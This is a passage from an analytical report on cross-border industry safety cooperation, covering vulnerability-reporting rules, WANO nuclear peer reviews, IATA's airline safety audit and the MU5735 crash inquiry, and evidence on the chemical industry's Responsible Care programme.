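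From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A maker has 24 hours to send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send more detail. The deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty covers far fewer flaws, because Chinese makers must also report flaws that only the finder knows about.

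Microsoft's test, as its spokesman worded it in 2025, could now cover European members as well as Chinese ones. An industry body that wanted to copy it would do better to ask whether a member must report flaws that nobody has yet exploited. It would also have to ask where each member does business, because the provisions apply to foreign companies that sell in China. A body with no Chinese members could therefore still have a member that must report to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign companies on the list of those that send MIIT flaws in their own industrial control products.

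## World Association of Nuclear Operators: can rivals inspect each other's plants?

Through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), foreign nuclear operators invite Chinese engineers into their plants to look for weaknesses, and Chinese operators invite foreigners into theirs. WANO's members also include Russian, Ukrainian and American companies. Microsoft, by contrast, now tells Chinese security companies less about the weaknesses in its products.

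### Why operators founded WANO

The accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 showed the danger of operators not learning from each other's near misses. Soviet engineers had seen the same type of reactor behave dangerously in an accident near Leningrad in 1975, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know about it. American operators had also failed to learn from an earlier incident. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and helped cause a partial meltdown. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier.

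After Three Mile Island, American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and share safety lessons. WANO applied the same idea worldwide, as the Slovak blogger Nanias recounts in *WANO pre jadrových vedcov?*. Operators signed its charter in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War. Its first leaders included the British electricity executive Lord Marshall, the Soviet minister Nikolai Lukonin and the American utility executive William Lee. WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a coordinating office in London.

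The founders reasoned that an accident at one company's plant would hurt the others too. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, expressed the same idea in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, although none were of the Chernobyl type. Germany later decided to close its plants because of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

Operators also have less to hide from each other than phone makers do, because a plant in Shandong cannot take customers from a plant in South Carolina. The companies that design and sell reactors do compete, but advice on running a plant is closer to the simple safety ideas that Jeffrey Ding thinks rivals can share.

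### What happens in a peer review

WANO held its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Reviews were voluntary until 2006, when members agreed to host one every six years, according to a timeline from WANO (2019). After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO shortened the interval to four years, with a follow-up visit halfway through.

A regional centre assembles a team from its own staff and engineers lent by other operators. The team usually has 20 to 30 people, who spend two or three weeks at the plant. Each covers one area, such as operations, maintenance, radiation protection or training. They compare what they see with WANO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which describe the results an excellent plant achieves. WANO tells members not to treat the criteria as a checklist.

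Most of the work is observation. Reviewers watch shift changes and repairs, go through records and interview staff, then look for a common cause behind what they have noticed. Suppose one reviewer sees a technician skip a step, another finds an outdated drawing in the control room, and a third finds that urgent repairs have waited for months. None of these findings is alarming alone, but together they may mean that managers tolerate shortcuts. The team would then write an "area for improvement" about the managers, which the plant might find harder to accept than a list of small faults. WANO also reviews head offices, because executives there decide budgets and staffing.

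The plant's senior management receives the report. WANO shares good practices with other members, who can look up review results on a closed website. Since Fukushima, WANO has also rated each plant from 1 to 5, on the scale INPO uses. It reviews new reactors separately before they first start up.

WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so a bad result mainly brings more attention. Its staff use a plant's results to decide how closely to work with it, and may send experts to help with a particular problem. The follow-up team checks whether the plant has dealt with the findings. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that review teams also check whether the plant has acted on WANO's recommendations from serious events elsewhere. At closed general meetings, chief executives see how the industry is performing, and a company that lags behind has to face its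 peers.

A plant can get worse in four years, so WANO has begun to collect data every quarter. Dalton (2026), in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*, reports that WANO tracks about 60 indicators, including maintenance backlogs, and that more than 400 reactors were in the system by the end of 2025.

### Why the reports stay secret

In a 2017 World Nuclear News interview, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, said that keeping reports confidential lets reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright". Every member signs a confidentiality agreement with WANO, as must any outsider who has a good reason to see a report. The agreements cover praise as well as criticism.

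WANO's governors argued for a long time after Fukushima about whether to publish the reports. They decided that WANO could explain how it works but would not publish its findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear body, makes many of its safety reviews available.

Because WANO keeps its reviews secret, people who live near a plant cannot find out whether it scored 1 or 5, or whether the operator fixed the problems reviewers raised. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that companies building their first plant cannot read the reviews of earlier start-ups if they have not yet joined. The secrecy would be much harder to defend if WANO were the only check, but national regulators have their own inspectors and can order a plant to close.

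Prozesky's argument is plausible, and Rees found American operators just as insistent on secrecy. But the argument also suits companies that want to avoid embarrassment, and nobody has tested whether reviewers would hold back if WANO published, say, a short summary after two years.

### Chinese members in all four centres

WANO members can choose a regional centre for its location or its expertise, so Chinese companies belong to all four centres. The table draws on the members WANO names in *Atlanta Centre*, *Paris Centre* and *Tokyo Centre*, as of May 2026, and on its list of governors.

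| Centre | Chinese members | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | State Power Investment Corporation, China Huaneng and three plant companies | INPO, Duke Energy, South Africa's Eskom |
| Moscow | Jiangsu Nuclear Power, which runs the Tianwan plant | Russia's Rosenergoatom |
| Paris | China General Nuclear (CGN) and nine plant companies | France's EDF, Ukraine's Energoatom |
| Tokyo | Seven plant companies in the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) group | Tokyo Electric, Kansai Electric |

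The pattern partly follows where the reactor designs came from. CGN built its first plant at Daya Bay with French technology, Tianwan's first reactors are Russian, and State Power Investment runs American-designed reactors at Haiyang. Chinese operators therefore learn from all four centres, while an American company usually deals with one.

Chinese executives have also helped to run WANO. Qian Zhimin and He Yu, both heads of CGN's predecessor company, served as WANO's president in 2010 and 2011 respectively. WANO's *Governance and structure* lists two Chinese executives on the current governing board: Zhang Yi of Jiangsu Nuclear Power, through the Moscow Centre, and Zou Zhengyu of CNNC's listed subsidiary, through the Tokyo Centre. The board also includes Alexander Shutikov, the head of Rosenergoatom, and Robert Willard, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific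 and now heads INPO.

WANO does not appear to publish how many reviews each country hosts. China has about 15 sites with working reactors, so a four-year cycle implies roughly four ordinary reviews a year, plus start-up reviews. WANO opened a Hong Kong branch in 2012 for the specialists who carry out start-up reviews, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* describes their work as mostly in China. WANO closed the branch in 2019, while it was setting up a larger office in Shanghai.

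WANO can review a Chinese plant without sending foreigners to the site. When the pandemic stopped travel, its Moscow Centre reviewed the new sixth reactor at Tianwan in January 2021 with Chinese experts at the plant and its own experts online. World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor* reports that the team on site included specialists from CNNC, which owns half of the plant. This was better than no review, but much weaker than a visit by outsiders, because the Chinese experts had a stake in the result and the foreigners could see only what the team sent them.

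It is also unclear how often Chinese engineers review plants in the United States. The Atlanta Centre has 11 staff, compared with 157 in Paris and 130 in Tokyo, and its director is also an INPO vice president, so INPO evidently does most reviews of American plants itself. But Chinese reviewers do go abroad. In October 2019 WANO named eight trainee team leaders for Shanghai, who had to qualify at another regional centre and travel on reviews before taking up their posts.

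### The office in Shanghai

In June 2017 WANO's council voted unanimously for a fifth regional centre, in Shanghai, on CNNC's initiative, according to China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017). The newspaper presented this as a step in carrying out Xi Jinping's call for China to take an active part in global governance. The district government that hosts the office says it will help promote the Belt and Road Initiative.

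The members moved more slowly, voting in February 2019 for a branch of the London office. The branch would first become a support centre and then, if the members approved it in another vote, a regional centre. Its first director was Joel Bohlmann, and each of the four existing centres supplied an expert to help train its staff. *WANO / Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office* (Dalton, 2020) reports that the branch's three deputy directors came from State Power Investment, CGN and CNNC's listed subsidiary.

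Chen Hua is now the director, and the office has 68 staff, compared with about 40 in the original plan. It has reached the second stage, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. China is building more reactors than any other country, so WANO would have needed more staff nearby in any case, though a critic of Chinese influence might see the official slogans as proof of a political project. London still controls the office, and foreign members can refuse the final step. A better measure of the office's independence will be whether foreign engineers lead reviews of Chinese plants from Shanghai, and whether its reports on those plants are as blunt as reports on other plants.

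### After Washington listed CGN

BIS put CGN and three related organisations on the Entity List in August 2019, accusing them of trying to obtain American nuclear technology for military use in China. The United States had already charged CGN in 2016 over help it had received from American nuclear experts. In 2018 the Department of Energy said it would presume against any new licence involving CGN.

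CGN kept its place in WANO despite all this. A CGN manager became a deputy director in Shanghai eight months after the listing, and in May 2026 the company was still a full member of the Paris Centre.

The listing would have caused more trouble if CGN had belonged to the Atlanta Centre. Most of the people who review its plants probably work for European operators, and their comments on Chinese shift handovers contain little American technology. An American reviewer could tell a CGN supervisor that the plant's staff do not check each other's work, but he might need a licence to explain how his own company rebuilt a pump. The Energy Department's rules have a quicker route for help with the operational safety of foreign civilian plants, though the department still has to approve each case.

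Those rules affected CGN's Taishan plant in 2021, when gas from damaged fuel rods was building up in the cooling water of one of its reactors. Framatome, the French company that had supplied the design, asked the Energy Department for permission to use American technical help, warning of an "imminent radiological threat", CNN reported. Chinese officials said that only about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that radiation had not leaked. EDF, which owns 30 per cent of the plant, said that it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France. CGN shut it down about a week later. What WANO's reviewers knew or advised is not public. The case shows that export controls can slow help with a real safety problem, even if they don't restrict membership of WANO.

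In June 2025, during the trade dispute, Reuters reported that the United States had suspended some licences to sell equipment to Chinese nuclear plants. State Power Investment had the most to lose among the Chinese members, because it relies on American suppliers for parts. A year later, both it and China Huaneng were still members of the Atlanta Centre. WANO had no parts contracts that could be suspended, and its rules do not require members to be on good terms with each other's governments.

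### Russia and Ukraine

WANO faced a much harder test in February 2022, when Russian troops seized the Chornobyl site. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*, they took the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March after fighting in which a projectile hit a training building. Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's working plants, belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre.

Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, asked the board of the Paris Centre to help stop what he called Russian nuclear terrorism. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported that on 31 March WANO's governing board accepted Energoatom's application to move to Paris with all its plants. The move formally included Zaporizhzhia, which Russia controlled.

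The move was easier because Energoatom had already begun it. WANO's Paris and Moscow centres jointly reviewed Ukraine's Rovno plant in 2017, and in October 2019 the two centres and Energoatom agreed that Paris would carry out all the company's reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

Chornobyl NPP, the separate company that looks after the closed Chornobyl plant, also left the Moscow Centre. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, it complained that the Moscow Centre had issued no statement condemning the Russian attacks, and gave this as its final reason for leaving. Slovakia's operator also moved to Paris in protest at the war, according to Nanias.

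WANO kept its Russian members. The heads of Rosenergoatom and EDF's nuclear business both sit on its governing board in London, and Ukraine's Energoatom is also a member. WANO's regional structure made this possible, because Ukrainians no longer have to let a Moscow team into their plants, while WANO can still send reviewers to Russian ones. When Tom Mitchell stepped down as WANO's chairman in 2025, he told World Nuclear News that the industry had "remained united" on safety (*WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*).

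Ukrainians have good reason to find that too generous. WANO's mission is to work "independent of geopolitical and national boundaries", but one member's government attacked another member's plant, and peer review cannot protect a plant from shelling. A normal review of Zaporizhzhia would need the consent of the Russians who run it and the trust of the Ukrainians who own it. The IAEA, which answers to governments, has kept inspectors there since September 2022.

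The argument for keeping Russia in WANO is that an accident at a Russian plant would also hurt Ukraine and everyone else. Russia has more than 30 reactors, and if WANO had expelled their operator, Rosenergoatom, it would have lost its only way to see how they are run. The argument is persuasive as long as Rosenergoatom still lets foreigners into its plants and acts on what they tell it, but outsiders cannot check whether it does either.

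Western operators have not always been so inclusive. Prozesky said INPO's forum for its international participants had largely excluded Russia and the former Soviet bloc "for obvious reasons". WANO took over the forum in 2017 and opened it to every operator.

### Do the reviews make plants safer?

The best evidence comes from INPO, because its reviews began earlier and other institutions backed them with penalties. Its members are all American operators, which know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant. INPO's ratings are secret, but the industry's insurers see them and consider them when setting premiums, so a bad rating costs money. INPO also shows the ratings to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting. A programme without such penalties has much less leverage over its members.

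Rees describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its managers for years, but they did little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning report on the company's top management, and its president and chairman left in early 1988. INPO had been right about the plant, but the directors listened only because the regulator had closed it.

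American plants became more reliable. A typical reactor had several automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, plants grew older and better understood, and companies had a strong financial reason to keep reactors running. No study has cleanly separated these causes.

Reviewers can also miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it.

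WANO's record before Fukushima is more troubling. In 2010 it told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had been peer reviewed. A year later a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant's sea defences were far too low, but WANO's reviewers looked at how plants were run and left design to others. WANO later added some elements of design to its reviews, which was sensible but takes reviewers closer to the kind of technical detail that export controls cover.

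WANO's *Peer review a potent catalyst for change* describes one success. A 2015 review at a plant of Japan's Kansai Electric found that recent changes had weakened safety during shutdowns, and the managers then changed how they ran the plant. But WANO chose this example and did not report how plants with similar findings fared when their managers did less.

The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. It liked the idea but warned that oil companies differ more from each other than nuclear operators do and have more commercial secrets to protect. Nuclear operators also find it hard to share practices. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) conclude in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* that operators in Japan, China and South Korea can adopt WANO's best practices and harmonise some of them,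 but that this remains hard.

A researcher with access to WANO's files could compare plants' ratings with their later incidents, and check whether Chinese or Russian plants get gentler reports when many of the reviewers come from their own country. Outsiders have only the operators' own announcements. CNNC, for example, advertises how many of its reactors have earned full marks on an index based on WANO's performance indicators, which plants report themselves. Even with the files, the effect of membership would be hard to measure, because nearly every operator belongs to WANO, leaving almost no unreviewed plants for comparison.

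## IATA: can safety audits and accident data cross borders?

The effect of outside safety checks is easier to study in airlines than in nuclear plants. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) audits its members and some other airlines, and it publishes accident rates for both the audited airlines and the many that have never taken the audit. Chinese airlines take part in the audit, and their government recognises the result. But when a China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, the Chinese authorities did not share most of what they learned.

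### How the audit works

IATA launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003 with help from American, Canadian, Australian and European regulators. The audit has been a condition of membership since 2006, according to IATA's *IOSA and the Evolution of Global Aviation Safety Standards* (2024). Airlines outside IATA can also take it. IATA (2026) counted 449 airlines on the IOSA register in May, including 94 non-members.

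The audit has 916 standards in eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance, cabin safety and cargo. For each standard that auditors check, an airline must show that it has written the requirement into its procedures and its staff follow it. For example, one standard requires pilots to complete training in the airline's own way of operating. An auditor would look for the rule in the training manual and then check some pilots' records.

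An audit takes at least 30 auditor-days, or six people working for five days. The airline must then correct any failings, and IATA checks the corrections before adding the airline to the register. Registration lasts 24 months, and an airline that has not completed a new audit by then normally loses its place.

Private firms used to carry out IATA's safety audits. IATA had accredited eight of them in 2006, but only four were left when one of the four, ARGUS PROS, published its *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024). Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024), only IATA may now carry out the audits. This avoids a weakness of GSMA's testing scheme, in which equipment makers choose their own laboratories. But the auditors now work for an association that the audited airlines fund and govern.

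IATA has also stopped checking every standard in every audit. If more aircraft are running off runways worldwide, for example, auditors examine the relevant standards closely and spend less time on minor ones that the airline has met repeatedly. In 2025 IATA carried out 229 of these "risk-based" audits, which covered fewer standards than the older kind but found twice as many failings on average. This is partly because auditors now look where they expect problems, but the older audits probably missed many failings too.

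The public register lists each airline's name, country and registration expiry date, with a note if IATA has suspended the airline or ordered an extra audit. It does not include the auditors' findings.

### What registration is worth to Chinese airlines

China's largest airlines, Air China, China Eastern, China Southern and Hainan Airlines, all belong to IATA and so have to stay on the register. Many smaller ones are members too. IATA's June 2026 member list includes Xiamen Airlines, Xizang Airlines and the freight carrier YTO Cargo, and its list from the previous December includes Loong Air and Lucky Air.

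China Southern first joined IATA's safety audit registry in 2006, after an audit by a Melbourne firm, according to Breaking Travel News' *China Southern passes IOSA audit*. It needed the registration to join SkyTeam, an alliance whose members included Delta and Air France, Travel Agent Central's *China Southern Receives IATA Nod* reported. China Southern has since left the alliance but still sells seats on foreign airlines' flights.

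The register matters most for codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights. A passenger who buys a ticket from United may end up on an Air China plane, so American regulators want evidence that Air China is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses IATA's audit when it approves foreign partners of American airlines, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) has written the audit into its guidance on foreign partners of Chinese airlines. If ten airlines wanted to sell seats on each other's flights and each had to inspect the other nine, they would need 90 audits. A common audit reduces that to ten. IATA says its audit has helped the industry avoid more than 6,400 audits.

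Washington and Beijing therefore both rely on the same industry body's judgement, which neither does for mobile equipment. This is probably because they fear different things in the two industries. Few people worry that Beijing might order Air China to fly unsafely. A regulator wants to know whether a foreign airline is competent, and an audit can help to answer that.

### Do audits prevent accidents?

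Airlines on the register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA's annual safety report (2026). These figures count accidents that caused costly damage as well as fatal crashes. In its June fact sheet, IATA treats the gap, which goes back to 2005, as proof that applying its standards improves safety.

But the two groups also differ in what they fly and where. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. Small regional airlines, which fly many of the turboprops, are less likely to need an IATA audit.

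A rough calculation shows how much the mix of aircraft could matter. Audited airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents, according to IATA's slides. At the rates above, they made about 31 million flights and other airlines about 8 million. Turboprops of all kinds made about 3.7 million. If unaudited airlines had flown all the turboprops, and every airline had the average accident rate for its type of aircraft, the unaudited group would have had 2.4 accidents per million flights and the audited group 1.0. That is nearly the whole gap, even if the audit had no effect. The assumption is extreme because many audited airlines fly turboprops, so the mix of aircraft must explain less than this, but it is only one of several differences between the groups.

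Geography is another factor in accident rates. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, while the rate in North Asia, which includes China, was 0.16, or one accident in the year. The register also loses weak airlines for reasons unrelated to what the audit teaches. If a national regulator grounds an airline, IATA suspends it from the register, which lowers the average accident rate of the remaining airlines without making any of them safer.

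Changes over time are more informative, but they do not show whether the audit itself made airlines safer. The insurance broker Gallagher (2023) published five-year averages based on IATA's data. Between 2013 and 2022 the accident rate of audited airlines fell from 1.90 to 0.88 per million flights, and that of other airlines fell from 4.07 to 2.37. Something other than the audit, such as newer aircraft or better regulators, must have helped the second group. The rate fell by 54 per cent for audited airlines and 42 per cent for the others, perhaps because of the audit or perhaps because richer airlines spent more on safety. Gallagher thought that each further audit was achieving less as airlines matured.

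A better test would follow the airlines that took their first audit when IATA made it compulsory and compare them with similar airlines that did not. IATA has the records to do this. The register is still useful to an airline looking for a partner, even if it only identifies airlines that were already safe.

### Three kinds of safety data

Audit results are only one kind of safety information that crosses borders, and different people control each kind. Airlines also pool data from ordinary flights, and governments investigate accidents.

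| Data | Who controls it | Who can see it | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | The audited airline | Partners and regulators that the airline approves | All Chinese IATA members that qualify for the audit; no manufacturers |
| Pooled flight and incident data | IATA, which removes names | Participating airlines, in combined form | Unknown, because IATA publishes totals without names |
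| Accident investigations | Usually the country where the crash happened | Countries with a stake in the inquiry, then the public if a report appears | Chinese airlines, and the aircraft maker COMAC if one of its planes crashes |

IATA keeps the audit reports and releases one only if the airline agrees and the reader signs a confidentiality agreement. It also refuses access to anyone whose national law might make the report public. Like Microsoft's limits on warnings to Chinese security companies, this rule depends on the recipient's legal duties. The Chinese government can still require a Chinese airline to hand over its own report, but that report describes only that airline, whereas a software company that passes on a confidential warning may expose other companies' customers.

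IATA also pools flight data from many airlines. Airliners record hundreds of measurements on every flight, which airlines search for signs of trouble, such as landings that are too fast. With the combined data, an airline can learn, for instance, whether its crews approach a particular airport too steeply more often than other airlines' crews do. A second IATA database collects incident reports. The reports in it of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A single airline could not have seen from its own reports how widespread the problem was.

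Only 174 of the 449 registered airlines contribute to either database, so passing the audit does not mean an airline shares its flight data. Chinese airlines need IATA's pool less because CAAC collects their flight recordings at a national centre. They may also need an official security assessment before sending recordings abroad, which China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules require for "important" data. Rules issued in 2024 limited this requirement to data that the authorities have identified as important, which could include recordings from airports that the air force also uses. American airlines have a separate pool run with the FAA, so the two countries with the most air traffic largely analyse their detailed recordings at home.

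### American and Chinese regulators

The American and Chinese governments have cooperated more on regulation than on flight data. In 2004 American agencies and companies, including Boeing, set up the Aviation Cooperation Program with China's aviation regulator, CAAC. The program trained Chinese officials and airline staff. China had several deadly crashes in the years before the program, but no Chinese airline had a fatal passenger crash from August 2010 to March 2022. In his 2012 book *China Airborne*, the American journalist James Fallows partly credited this kind of help for China's better record. Strict Chinese regulators and new aircraft must also have contributed.

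China has sometimes helped foreign regulators in turn. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. The FAA then invited foreign regulators, including CAAC, to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. The group kept working after the US government blacklisted Huawei that May, and it published a critical report in October. CAAC cleared the plane to return in December 2021, a year after the FAA did.

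Under a 2005 agreement, with detailed procedures added in 2017, the American and Chinese regulators can each rely on part of the other's work when approving aircraft. This has mostly helped Boeing sell planes in China. The FAA has not approved the C919, COMAC's rival to the 737, so American airlines cannot fly it. In 2025, during the trade dispute, the US government also suspended export licences for the C919's engines for several weeks. The agreement does not depend on trade relations, but outsiders can tell little about how much the regulators still work together under it.

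### The crash of flight MU5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. The airline was on IATA's audit register because it was a member.

The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, puts the country where a crash happens in charge of the inquiry. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, with the manufacturer as an adviser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore joined China's inquiry into the China Eastern 737 crash, and Chinese investigators sent both flight recorders to its laboratory in Washington. The NTSB recovered sound from the cockpit voice recorder, gave the files to China and kept no copy, according to View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash*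 (2026).

An investigating country should publish a final report within a year if it can, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. In statements in 2023 and 2024, CAAC reported no faults in the aircraft or problems with the crew's qualifications, but did not explain the crash. It issued no statement in 2025 or 2026. View from the Wing reports that the Chinese authorities refused requests for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security or social stability.

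On 1 May 2026 the NTSB released its report on the recorders. A Chinese citizen had requested it under the US Freedom of Information Act, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un avion ar fi fost prăbușit intenționat în China*, which relays the Daily Mail. At 29,000 feet, the fuel switches of both engines moved to the cutoff position at the same time. A pilot has to pull each switch up before it will move, so an accidental cutoff is unlikely. The control wheel then turned back and forth as the plane rolled. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told WTOP News that this looked like a struggle in the cockpit but was not conclusive (*Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane crash*, 2026).

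The data provide limited evidence because the flight recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet and investigators could validate only about 150 of roughly 1,000 measurements. *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) reports that the aviation analyst David Soucie told CNN nobody had tried to restart the engines, since the switches stayed off. But someone could have tried after the recording stopped. The data also can't identify which of the three pilots in the cockpit moved the switches.

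The NTSB said in May that it had found no safety issues, according to *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off ahead of deadly 2022 crash* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Safety issues were the most urgent concern for other airlines, which fly thousands of similar Boeings, but they still do not know why the plane crashed. If a pilot crashed it on purpose, they need to know whether colleagues or doctors had noticed anything wrong and whether the airline could have acted.

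Other countries have published such findings. After a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus into a French mountain in 2015, French investigators issued a full report within a year, including his medical history, and European regulators then required psychological assessments and support programmes for pilots. A month after an Air India plane crashed in June 2025, India disclosed that its fuel switches had moved. But Egypt, like China, has also resisted, rejecting the NTSB's finding that a co-pilot's actions had caused the 1999 EgyptAir crash. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of accident reports as required between 2019 and 2023, with 67 per cent in North Asia and 78 per cent in North America.

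The Chinese government has wanted other countries to be open when Chinese citizens died abroad. In 2014 it publicly pressed Malaysia to share the satellite data on flight MH370, which had disappeared with more than 150 Chinese passengers on board.

American law requires the NTSB to keep its records of a foreign inquiry confidential until the other country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, and then to release them. This is a simpler explanation for the American release than frustration with CAAC, which is how View from the Wing interpreted it. China could therefore delay its own report but not keep the American records secret indefinitely. China still holds the cockpit recording, which might reveal who moved the switches.

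## Responsible Care: does joining make a company safer?

The effect of joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is easier to measure than that of IATA's audit, because American chemical plants must report their toxic releases every year. Economists have used these reports to compare members' plants with similar ones outside the programme. Chinese companies joined in large numbers in September 2015, five weeks after one of the country's worst industrial accidents.

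### From Canada to a global charter

In 1983, after a series of chemical disasters abroad, the Canadian government commissioned twelve industry leaders to study how far it should regulate their industry. Jean Bélanger, who headed the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, asked its members to sign a statement of guiding principles. The association, now the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), launched Responsible Care in 1985, according to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care Canada*. The work had begun before December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

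Bhopal gave companies elsewhere a reason to copy the Canadians. According to the Chemical Institute of Canada, Bélanger briefed Union Carbide's head office during its internal review. American companies were also losing public support. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By the programme's fortieth anniversary, CIAC counted 73 countries and 96 of the 100 largest chemical producers in it.

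The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport and product handling after sale. They set out what a company should do but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so King and Lenox thought a company could comply by using less office paper.

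Chief executives can also sign the Global Charter of the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members are mostly national associations. By signing, a multinational promises to apply Responsible Care wherever it operates, even in countries without a local programme, according to *Global Charter* by the South African association CAIA. The charter's 2015 revision added stricter requirements on process safety and plant security, according to ICCA's *Our Unified Vision*.

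At first, each American member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes, and one of its directors called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In Canada, auditors examine each member every three years, and CIAC puts their reports on its website.

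### Why a company might join and do nothing

Chemical companies share a reputation because most of the public cannot tell one from another. Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and each can spend $10 million a year on safety. Each company that does so brings $0.5 million in goodwill to every company in the industry, including itself. If they all spend the money, each gains $50 million for its $10 million. But a company that quietly spends nothing still gains $49.5 million, so it does better by leaving the work to the others, which is known as the free-rider problem. A very large company with a famous name may escape this problem if its own spending earns it more than $10 million in goodwill.

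Responsible Care could solve the problem by reserving its name for companies that follow its safety practices. That fails if outsiders cannot see which companies follow them and the association will not expel those that don't. A careless company then has the most to gain from joining, because it acquires a respectable name and, after an accident, can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide their record, and moral hazard when companies stop trying once they have joined. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats both as persistent threats to such programmes. Even an association that wants to punish members may find it hard, because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other.

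The American membership fitted this theory fairly well. In 1990, companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or concentrated on chemicals, or if they polluted more than was normal for their size and line of business. The heavier polluters might have joined to learn from better companies or to hide among them. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later.

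### What happened at American plants

King and Lenox studied chemical releases from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the total with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally release. Responsible Care members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members.

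King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

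The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If those that find pollution hard to cut join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow keener to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so economists can compare it more fairly with a similar plant outside the programme.

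Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Their method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another, which is doubtful for a company like Dow. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither Gamper-Rabindran and Finger nor King and Lenox found that members, on average, cut pollution faster than other companies.

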